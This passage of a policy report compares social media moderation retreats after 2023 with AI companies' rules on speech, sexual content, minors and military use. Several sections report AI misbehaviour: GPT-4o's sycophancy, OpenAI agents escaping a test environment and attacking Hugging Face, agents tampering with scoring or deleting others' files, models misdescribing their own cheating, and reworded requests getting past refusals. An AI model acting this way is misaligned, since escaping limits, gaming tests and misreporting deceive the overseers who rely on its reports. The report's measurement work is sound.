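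The court therefore faced a version of the shared-cause question, since several companies had made similar decisions while one outside party was pressing all of them. It asked for proof about a particular person and a particular post, which is a harder standard than a historian would use. Mark Zuckerberg later gave the complaint some support in an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee. He wrote that senior officials had pressed Meta for months over Covid-19 posts and that he regretted not objecting more openly, but also that the decisions had been Meta's own.

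### Pressure after 2023

Zuckerberg was writing to a committee with power over his company. Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023, and in February the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, demanded documents from Alphabet (which owns Google and YouTube), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft about their dealings with the Biden administration. That July he prepared a vote to hold Zuckerberg in contempt of Congress, then suspended it after Meta produced more documents. In a book published in 2024, Trump threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he interfered in that year's election.

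Trump had also sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2021 for suspending him. The cases were weak because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. A judge dismissed the one against Twitter in 2022, but all three companies settled after Trump won the 2024 election.

| Company | Settled | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | January 2025 | $25 million |
| X | February 2025 | about $10 million |
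| YouTube | September 2025 | $24.5 million |

The sums were trivial to Meta and YouTube. Meta's was equal to a little over an hour of its 2025 advertising revenue. Companies often settle to save trouble, but paying to end lawsuits they would probably have won suggests Meta and YouTube valued the president's goodwill. Meta settled about three weeks after it loosened its rules, and YouTube settled six days after it offered banned video makers a way back. The settlements came too late to have caused those changes, but both may well have had the same cause.

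The administration then acted against individuals. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". In December the State Department instructed consular officers by cable to check applicants' work histories for jobs in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety. It also barred five Europeans that month, including Breton and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

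On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg blocked the visa policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). A coalition of technology researchers had brought the case. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026) quotes Boasberg's evidence that the policy had already deterred people: one member stopped travelling abroad, and a British academic censored her own writing. Boasberg declined to review individual visa denials. The policy came too late to explain the rule changes of early 2025, but it could make it harder to rebuild safety teams, since many people who do this work are not American.

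### The reflection problem

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski used the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of distinguishing copying from a shared cause. An observer who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection move together cannot tell which one controls the other. Likewise, similar behaviour in a group does not show that its members influence one another, since they may have been alike to begin with.

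Average strictness across platforms cannot show how much of a change came from political pressure and how much from platforms following one another. If political pressure directly lowers each platform's strictness on a 100-point scale, and each platform also moves by some fraction *b* of any change in the group's average, the average falls by the direct effect divided by (1 − *b*). Different combinations of pressure and imitation can therefore produce the same fall.

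- If nobody copies (*b* = 0) and pressure lowers each platform by 20 points, the average falls by 20.
- If platforms copy half of any change (*b* = 0.5) and pressure lowers each by only 10 points, the first fall of 10 leads to another 5, then 2.5, and so on, until the average has again fallen by 20.

The 20-point fall alone is not enough to work out *b*. Manski proposed using other information, such as experiments, knowledge of who influences whom, or what people say about their reasons. Nobody can run an experiment on Meta's rules, but we can ask four questions that use the other kinds of information.

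| Question | If platforms copied the first mover | If politics was a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| When did rivals move? | Soon after the first mover | Soon after a political change |
| Who moved most? | Its closest competitors | Companies with most at stake in Washington |
| Did the same companies tighten other rules? | No, if this was a general race downward | Yes, where governments wanted stricter rules |
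| What reasons did they give? | The rival's example | Elections, officials or the public mood |

### When rivals moved

The next table lists the main moves by Twitter's rivals alongside Twitter's nearest matching change and the latest gain in Republican power, either control of the House in January 2023 or the November 2024 election.

| Move | Time since Twitter's change | Time since the political change |
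|---|---|---|
| Meta lets Trump return, January 2023 | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| YouTube lets Trump return, March 2023 | 4 months | 10 weeks |
| YouTube allows false claims about the 2020 election, June 2023 | 16 months | 5 months |
| YouTube leaves more public-interest videos up, December 2024 | No clear match | 6 weeks |
| Meta's broad retreat, January 2025 | 21 months | 9 weeks |
| LinkedIn edits its wording on gender identity, July 2025 | 27 months | 8 months |
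| YouTube offers banned video makers a way back, September 2025 | 34 months | 10 months |

The intervals in the last column are shorter in every row that allows a comparison, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The two political dates fall later than most of Twitter's changes, so they were bound to be closer to the other companies' changes. The pause between August 2023 and December 2024 is stronger evidence of a shared cause. In that period, the only notable loosening of this kind by Meta or YouTube was Meta's removal of its last special penalties on Trump, in July 2024, even though X was as loose as ever. Several changes then came within ten months of Trump's election. Copying alone doesn't explain why rivals would stop and start again, though companies may have avoided changing political rules during a campaign.

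Dates cannot settle the moves of early 2023, because Republicans won the House only twelve days after Musk bought Twitter.

### Who moved, and who did not

On the whole, a platform's exposure to the federal government is a better predictor of whether it changed its policies than its similarity to X. The networks most like X are Threads, Bluesky and Mastodon. Bluesky hired more moderators after Trump's election, and Threads loosened its rules only in January 2025, eighteen months after it opened, together with Facebook and Instagram. LinkedIn barely competes with X but still changed its wording. Reddit and Pinterest made no retreat comparable to those of Meta and Google. They have far less business with the federal government than those two companies, which were both fighting federal competition cases.

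TikTok doesn't fit easily with government pressure as the shared cause. In early 2025 it depended on Trump more than any rival did, because he was deciding whether to enforce a law that would ban it in the United States, but it kept working with fact-checkers. The dispute over TikTok was about its Chinese ownership, so perhaps looser rules would not have helped it much.

### Rules for minors

Companies that loosened their rules on political speech also tightened their rules for teenagers around the same time. In September 2024, four months before Meta's retreat, Instagram began placing teenagers in accounts that are private by default and limit who can message them. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to relax the settings. Meta extended these accounts to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025. In August 2025, YouTube began estimating the ages of American users so that it could apply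 its teenage settings to people who had given a false birth date. A month later, it offered banned video makers a way to return to the platform.

Governments wanted these changes. Dozens of American states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users. Australia barred under-16s from major platforms in December 2025, and Britain has announced a similar ban. In the United States, politicians of both parties support stricter rules for children, while Republicans led the demand for looser rules on political speech. Meta and YouTube changed each set of rules in the direction governments wanted.

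This pattern counts against a general race downward, in which companies cut moderation wherever a rival has. It is weaker evidence against narrower copying, since a company could follow X on hate speech and ignore it on protecting teenagers. Introducing new protections also does not mean that companies enforce them well. Loyens & Loeff report that in April 2026 the Commission accused Meta of failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram.

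### The reasons companies gave

Zuckerberg cited both influences when he announced Meta's changes. He called the recent elections "a cultural tipping point" towards free speech and said Meta would replace fact-checkers with notes like those on X. Asked that day whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said, "Probably." Alphabet made its offer to banned video makers in a letter to Jordan's committee, where it also said that Biden officials had pressed it to remove Covid-19 videos that did not break its rules.

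These statements are not fully reliable, because a company that wants a politician's favour has reason to say that the politician's side was right all along, and a company accused of caving in has reason to say that it followed its principles. But Meta had little to gain in Washington by crediting a competitor, so Zuckerberg's praise of X's Community Notes is probably the most reliable part of his explanation.

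### How far each explanation gets

Politics explains the timing of the changes from December 2024 onwards, which rules changed and most of which companies changed them, while copying explains the form of some changes. X's Community Notes came first, YouTube tried something similar in June 2024, and Meta and TikTok followed in 2025. EFCSN attributes the spread to X's example, though it represents the fact-checkers whom such notes might replace and judges the notes largely ineffective. The two explanations cannot be separated for early 2023, and Meta had already set the date for reconsidering Trump's suspension.

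The best comparison available is between Meta in the United States and Meta in the European Union. Meta competes with X in both places but dropped fact-checkers only in the United States, which suggests that X's example was not enough on its own. In March 2026, EFCSN still described Meta's European programme as a model for the industry. But Meta's rewritten hateful conduct rule applied worldwide. European law gave Meta a reason to keep a fact-checking programme it had promised regulators to run, but did not stop it from allowing insults that are mostly lawful in the EU.

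## How AI providers differ from social media platforms

AI companies face most of the same outside forces as social media companies, but advertisers matter much less to them and businesses that buy their models matter much more.

| Force | How it reaches an AI company | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They cancel a subscription or put the same question to another chatbot | Strong, because they leave no friends behind |
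| Business customers | They build the model into their own products and can change supplier | Strong, mostly in favour of predictable answers |
| Advertisers | They buy space in some free chatbots | Weak so far |
| App stores and payment companies | They distribute the apps and process subscriptions | Weak for large companies, strong for small ones |
| Governments | They regulate, investigate and buy models | Strong, but often on one company at a time |
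| Cover from a first mover | A rival draws the criticism first | Plausible but unmeasured |

### Who pays

According to press reports in October 2025, about 70 percent of OpenAI's recurring revenue came from people paying for ChatGPT, though only about one user in twenty paid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earned about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses.

A business customer has some of the influence over an AI company that an advertiser has over a social network, but its concern is narrower. An advertiser on YouTube worries about every video its ad might run beside, while an airline with a chatbot on its website cares about the answers its passengers get, not what the same model writes for a novelist. The AI company can therefore give customers different settings instead of applying one strict rule to everyone. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, note that a bank mainly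 needs to know whether a model follows the rules that bind the bank, which general safety tests do not measure.

AI providers came to advertising late. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that they were only exploring it in 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said it would keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Unlike removing ads from a video, withholding them from a conversation takes no income from a creator, so a chatbot company can satisfy advertisers without banning the subject.

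### What subscriptions do to moderation

In *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang compare a platform funded by advertising with one that charges its users. They place users evenly on a scale from 0 (mildest) to 1 (most extreme). All users enjoy posting, the extreme ones most. They also gain up to *v* from reading, but lose something for each post more extreme than their own. The platform removes all posts above a cut-off. With advertising, it earns a fixed sum per user, so it maximizes its audience. With subscriptions, it also sets a fee and maximizes the fee times the audience.

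The table works out their formulas for *v* = 0.32. The first column, *α*, is what the most extreme user gains from posting.

| Value of posting (*α*) | Platform funded by advertising | Platform funded by subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.38 | Removes posts by the most extreme 20% of users | Removes posts by the most extreme 54% |
| About 0.38 to 0.8 | Removes posts by the most extreme 20% | Removes nothing |
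| Above 0.8 | Removes nothing | Removes nothing |

Subscriptions push a platform towards either no moderation or heavy moderation. Without moderation, the fee drives away mild users first, and those who remain mind extreme posts less. A platform that does moderate removes a lot of content and charges a lower fee to attract mild users. The two platforms in the study's sample that did not moderate both relied mainly on subscriptions, while platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules than the rest. Hired readers graded the policy texts, so this comparison does not measure enforcement.

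The result does not carry over directly to chatbots. The platform in the model moderates to protect users from one another's posts, but chatbot users do not see what others ask. In Madio and Quinn's model, the platform moderates to keep advertisers, who also matter little to AI companies. Both commercial reasons for strict rules are therefore weak for an AI company, so its strictness has to come mainly from business customers, legal risk, governments or its own convictions. Products that publish what their users generate, such as Grok on X, are closer to social media.

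### Leaving without losing friends

Sasaki and Langbort found that a popular platform can stay strict when its users would lose contact with friends by leaving. Chatbot users don't have that tie. If they leave, they lose their saved conversations and whatever the chatbot has learned about them, and they have to change some habits. A business that switches also has to test its product again with the new model.

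Someone whose chatbot refuses a request can paste it into a rival's and keep both accounts, so a company with a strict rule may lose individual requests long before it loses a customer. Competition over refusals is therefore more immediate than competition over posts. But most requests are far from anything the rules prohibit, and people who switch chatbots cannot bring their friends with them the way groups do in Dwork and colleagues' example.

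A company can also loosen a rule for some users without the others noticing. OpenAI planned to do this with an adult mode but shelved it.

### App stores, payment companies and clouds

Apple and Google distribute the main chatbot apps through their app stores, whose rules on pornography apply to those apps. Grok's app nevertheless stayed in the stores during the January 2026 scandal over sexualised images. Card companies have more power over small sites. Civitai, for example, lost card payments in 2025. Large business customers usually pay by invoice or through a cloud company, which avoids the card networks.

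Cloud companies are possible gatekeepers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google host and resell AI companies' models, and a host can take a service offline, as Amazon did with Parler. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they have much to lose by cutting off the companies they back.

### Governments, one company at a time

Tao and colleagues compared 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies, from 2021 to August 2025, with the dates of 18 product launches and regulatory actions. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis for using data a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Irish regulators went to court over X's use of posts to train Grok. Few events were followed by changes at several companies at once, and the policies showed little visible change after a 2023 American executive order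 on AI. Tao and colleagues claim only that the dates line up, not that the events caused the changes.

Regulators also say less about a model's answers than companies do. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 rules from 11 documents and asked which ones an AI system could obey or break in a single response. About 68 percent of the rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications met this test, compared with 25 percent in financial conduct regulation and 32 percent in laws on AI transparency. Laws mostly bind the company, for example by requiring it to design a system that discloses it is an AI.

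Governments buy AI companies' products, which gives them leverage they seldom had over social networks. They can threaten to stop buying without passing a new law.

### Cover from a first mover

Newton's argument about Musk should apply to AI companies in principle, since they also fear bad publicity, but they may need a rival's cover less often. A company can make a model more permissive without editing any document, and outsiders may not notice until someone runs a test. Cover matters more when a company has to rewrite a published commitment, and some safety frameworks already have competitor clauses that would let it cite a rival's conduct as justification.

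### Liability for what a model writes

A chatbot's answer is text that the company's own product generated, so Section 230 probably does not cover it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

Early court cases over chatbot output have gone both ways. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue most of her claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and the case later settled. The same month a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warned users that the model makes mistakes. Companies that use chatbots can be liable too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed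 about fares.

Legal risk is a shared cause of AI companies' content policies because it pushes all of them towards caution on the same subjects, such as suicide, defamation and dangerous instructions. It does much less to discourage rude jokes or political opinions. Legal risk could still weaken if companies competed to loosen their safeguards, because courts often consider industry practice when deciding whether a company was negligent. If every company dropped a safeguard, a plaintiff would find it harder to argue that any one of them had been careless.

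### Freely downloadable models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run some AI models, and the developer then has no practical way to enforce its rules. Users can retrain such a model so that it stops refusing requests. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Almost 650,000 had licences. About 12 percent of those licences restricted how the model could be used, as the licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma do. About 62 percent were ordinary open-source licences, like those for Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral's models. The paper found that tools for detecting violations were severely lacking.

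Downloadable models are a permanent competitor with looser rules. Social media platforms have had looser rivals too, but Voat needed other users to be worth visiting, while a downloaded model is useful to one person alone. This limits what a strict rule at OpenAI or Anthropic can prevent. It also gives their customers an alternative, though running a model takes skill and money, and the strongest models are not available to download.

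A competitor that has always been permissive cannot explain why a company changes its rules in a particular month, just as X's permissiveness could not explain why Meta waited until January 2025 to change its own. The release of a stronger free model could explain the timing, because companies that sell access to their models would then lose more business by refusing requests.

### Training a rule into a model

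A social media company can change a rule by telling its moderators and adjusting its filters. An AI company has to train most of its rules into the model, and may add filters that check requests and answers. Training is imprecise, so a model can break a rule that the company still wants it to follow.

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's behaviour policy, the Model Spec, prohibited this. The company blamed how it had weighted feedback in training, according to *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. No rule had changed in either case, but an observer who saw only the conduct could have mistaken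 either one for a loosened policy.

### Shared wording in documents

Some AI companies' documents contain very similar wording. Anthropic's privacy policy of March 2023 had a clause on feedback such as thumbs-up ratings, and xAI's policy of October 2024 contained nearly the same clause, with small changes such as "Grok" for "Claude". Tao and colleagues think Alibaba may have borrowed from Anthropic too. They suggest that legal teams facing a new kind of data copied a competitor to avoid leaving something out.

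This is evidence of copying only in policies about data, because Tao and colleagues excluded usage policies. The overlap could also come from a shared template. McDuff and colleagues found similar overlap in the licences of downloadable models, where some licences restrict use in almost identical words.

### Four models describing their own rules

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3) to describe their rules for 45 categories of harmful request. A judge model sorted each answer into one of four types: always refuse, refuse unless certain conditions hold, let both conditions and framing (such as fiction) matter, or too vague to classify. All four models' answers were of the same type in only 5 of the 45 categories.

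That figure overstates the disagreement between companies. Two of the four models came from OpenAI, and the published counts imply that those two matched in at most 16 categories. DeepSeek and Llama, which come from different companies, matched in about 32. Much of the variation is therefore between kinds of model. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models, was also the judge.

The models' behavior matched their descriptions poorly. DeepSeek described an absolute rule in 34 categories and GPT-4.1 in 9, yet they refused 66 and 67 percent of 450 plainly harmful requests. When Mittal reworded the requests, the rates fell to 14 and 23 percent. Models' accounts of their own conduct were unreliable in other tests too. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models that had tried to cheat on its tests about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

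### Models tested against published specifications

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used GPT-4.1 to write 2,360 prompts that tested each statement in the documents, and had models judge the answers. When each company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's followed its document 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Google's document was a set of rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, so its figure is weak evidence of whether Google kept a promise about Gemini. The judges also sometimes read the documents too literally, marking models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's text called for generic advice and a disclaimer.

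Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did, though OpenAI's did better on particular points, such as refusing briefly and without preaching.

Rhodes and Singer repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer documents and eight models, including some from companies that had written neither document. Those companies' models also scored higher on Anthropic's constitution, its main behaviour policy, than on OpenAI's Model Spec, so the constitution is probably easier to satisfy. After adjusting for the difference in difficulty, no model did significantly better on its own company's document.

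Models still differed in how often they broke the firmest rules in their own company's document. Claude Haiku broke them in none of 88 tests, Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87 and GPT-4o in 58 of 160. GPT-4o was sixteen months older than the Model Spec version that Rhodes and Singer used. On a matched set of tests, the newer GPT-5.5 broke 32 percent of the firm rules, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4o and 22 to 23 percent for the two Claude models.

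The main judge was an Anthropic model. Judges from Google and OpenAI gave different levels but almost the same ranking. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited material. Companies are most likely to agree on these subjects, so the study may understate how alike their models are.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary, such as deleting another team's files to free up space.

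| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four downloadable models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so small gaps in the table mean little, and also notes that Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for either point to explain. No company wants its agents to tamper with a score, so the gap shows how unevenly companies have trained agents not to, rather than a difference in their policies on cheating.

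The other results vary with the behaviour tested. Gray Swan estimates that a single request for help with biological weapons, which every major company forbids, has a 2.9 percent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 6.2 percent chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. In AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests, five OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in those tests, the reverse of the order at the top of Gray Swan's table, though AISI tested older models on different tasks.

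Google's two models in the table differ almost as much as any two companies' models do, so comparing one model from each company on a single date cannot show whether their policies are converging. Finding that out would take repeated tests of successive models, compared with the dates when each company changed its rules.

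## AI rules on sexual content, minors and military use

Between 2024 and 2026, the large AI companies changed their rules on sexual content, users under 18 and military customers. Some tightened one of these rules in the same months they loosened another.

### Grok's sexual modes and OpenAI's plan for erotica

xAI moved first on sexual content. In July 2025 it gave its Grok app animated "companions", one of which flirted with users and would undress to lingerie. In August it added a "spicy" setting to its image and video generator, which allowed partial nudity. On 14 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He explained that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health, and that it now wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

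The three-month gap is consistent with copying, but OpenAI was considering the change before Grok's companions existed. In May 2024, it wrote in the first version of its Model Spec that it was exploring whether to allow such material in age-appropriate settings. Grok may have led OpenAI to act sooner, though nothing OpenAI published shows that it did. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest backers, faced the same rivals, but Mustafa Suleyman, who ran its consumer AI division, said in October 2025 that it would not offer erotica.

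In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, in public replies, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the photographs were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so the scandal was mostly a failure of enforcement, though xAI had made enforcement harder by advertising a "spicy" setting.

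X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later it said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general, Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, but both apps stayed.

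### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI missed its December date, moved the launch into early 2026, and shelved the plan in March after staff, outside advisers and investors objected. Its system for predicting users' ages, which guesses from signals like the subjects a person asks about and when they log in, was also wrong more than 10 percent of the time. If the errors fell evenly, a service with 10 million teenage users would treat more than a million of them as adults. OpenAI could set the system to assume that doubtful users are minors, but it would then lock out more adults or make them prove their age with a document. In September 2026 the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

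Grok's excesses probably made a milder, age-checked product harder to launch, if they had any effect. On Newton's account of how Musk gave other companies cover, they should have made it easier. The Grok scandal set off investigations and a new law that applied to every company with an image generator, and it made sexual AI products in general look dangerous. OpenAI did not cite Grok as a reason for stopping, so the evidence for this effect is the timing.

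### The EU ban on "nudification"

A few months after the scandal, European legislators added a ban on "nudification" to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, it covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that make images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent.

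The ban covers apps built to undress people and, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, providers of general-purpose models that lack reasonable safeguards. ComplexDiscovery reports that a provider breaks the law if making such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the result is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. Suppose an image generator refuses to undress a photographed woman but complies whenever a user calls the picture a medical illustration. Anyone can repeat that trick, so the provider would probably be liable. A single failure that nobody can reproduce would probably not make it liable. Fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

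A rule with that penalty should make large providers' safeguards against such images more alike, without any of them copying another. It does not cover written erotica about fictional adults, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's plan. It has also changed little so far for sites built to digitally undress people. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular were still reachable in the EU the day after the ban began.

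### Protections for teenagers

Over the same period, AI companies tightened their rules for minors. The table lists each main change with the pressure that came shortly before it.

| Date | Change | Pressure shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, gives under-18s a more cautious model | A mother sues it over her 14-year-old son's death, October 2024 |
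| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue it in August 2025 |
| October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters | In August, reporters reveal internal guidelines that allowed "sensual" chats with children |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | More lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a new California law |
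| January 2026 | OpenAI begins predicting users' ages, and Meta pauses teenagers' access to AI characters | California's law takes effect |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches a teenage version of ChatGPT | Further lawsuits over deaths and self-harm |

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. A California law signed the next month requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The companies must also take steps to keep sexual material from users they know to be minors, and must remind those users every three hours that they are talking to software. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required a procedure for suicidal users since November 2025.

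*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI gives by default to anyone it identifies as 13 to 17. This version has stricter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit material, and it isn't allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. Parents who link their accounts can block access at set hours and receive alerts about a few serious risks, now including eating disorders, but they can't read the conversations.

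Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, thought from early impressions that ChatGPT for Teens was unlikely to improve matters much. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, gave the product that label in October 2026 after it failed in five key areas during extensive testing. OpenAI has certainly added written protections for teenagers, but it is much less certain that their conversations have become safer.

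### A cascade or shared liability

Character.AI's early changes allow a comparison that was rarely possible with social media, because OpenAI had an example to follow from December 2024, before any family had sued it over a teenager's death. OpenAI did not introduce parental controls in the next eight months. It announced them on 2 September 2025, a week after Raine's parents sued. Meta acted after its own embarrassment. Each company acted when it was in trouble itself, which suggests that liability and public anger prompted the changes, rather than a rival's example.

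The companies also settled on different rules. Character.AI shut minors out of its main product, while OpenAI built a product for them. Character.AI sells long conversations with invented characters, and it would have been hard to make those safe for a 14-year-old without ending them. Teenagers can use ChatGPT for other things, such as chemistry homework, that don't involve such conversations.

Liability could still turn one company's change into pressure on the next, because courts consider industry practice and a rival's safeguard is evidence of what was possible. The same reasoning applies within one company. Elgan argues that the teenage version of ChatGPT is an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to for adults, and a lawyer for an adult user could make the same point. If courts accept such arguments, each new safeguard would increase the legal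 risk for companies without it, and the tightening would become a policy cascade. So far, shared liability explains the timing of the changes well enough without a cascade.

### Military rules before 2026

OpenAI was the first to change its rules on military use. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It said some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with a Pentagon research agency, fit its mission.

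Google followed in February 2025, when it deleted its promises not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It had made those promises in 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google also let the Maven contract lapse. The deletion came thirteen months after OpenAI's change and fifteen days after Trump returned to office. In its announcement, Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. That is competition between countries rather than with OpenAI, though a company would be unlikely to admit that it was responding to a rival.

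Anthropic also loosened its rules for the military, by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. The contract terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

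### The Pentagon's demand

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then made its own rule for all suppliers. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department had to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July (Department of War, 2026).

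| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept them |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses to drop its last two limits |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reaches its own agreement |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
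| 28 April | Google confirms a deal for classified work |
| 1 May | The Pentagon names eight companies that have agreed to lawful use on classified networks |

Anthropic had already agreed to give up most of its restrictions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the remaining two by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law had not foreseen what AI makes possible in surveillance. At the meeting of 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and cut it off from military work. Alternatively, he threatened to treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

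Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts reached conflicting results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one designation and the wider bans. She found that the government was free to choose another supplier but had punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic met that test because it shapes Claude each time it trains a new version.

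Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree.

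### What other suppliers accepted

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of OpenAI's contract, which lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it still keeps three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It relies on technical control more than on the contract. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own filters, and its staff are involved. OpenAI says this protects the limits better than Anthropic's earlier contract did, and it has a point on enforcement, since Anthropic's limits were only written terms.

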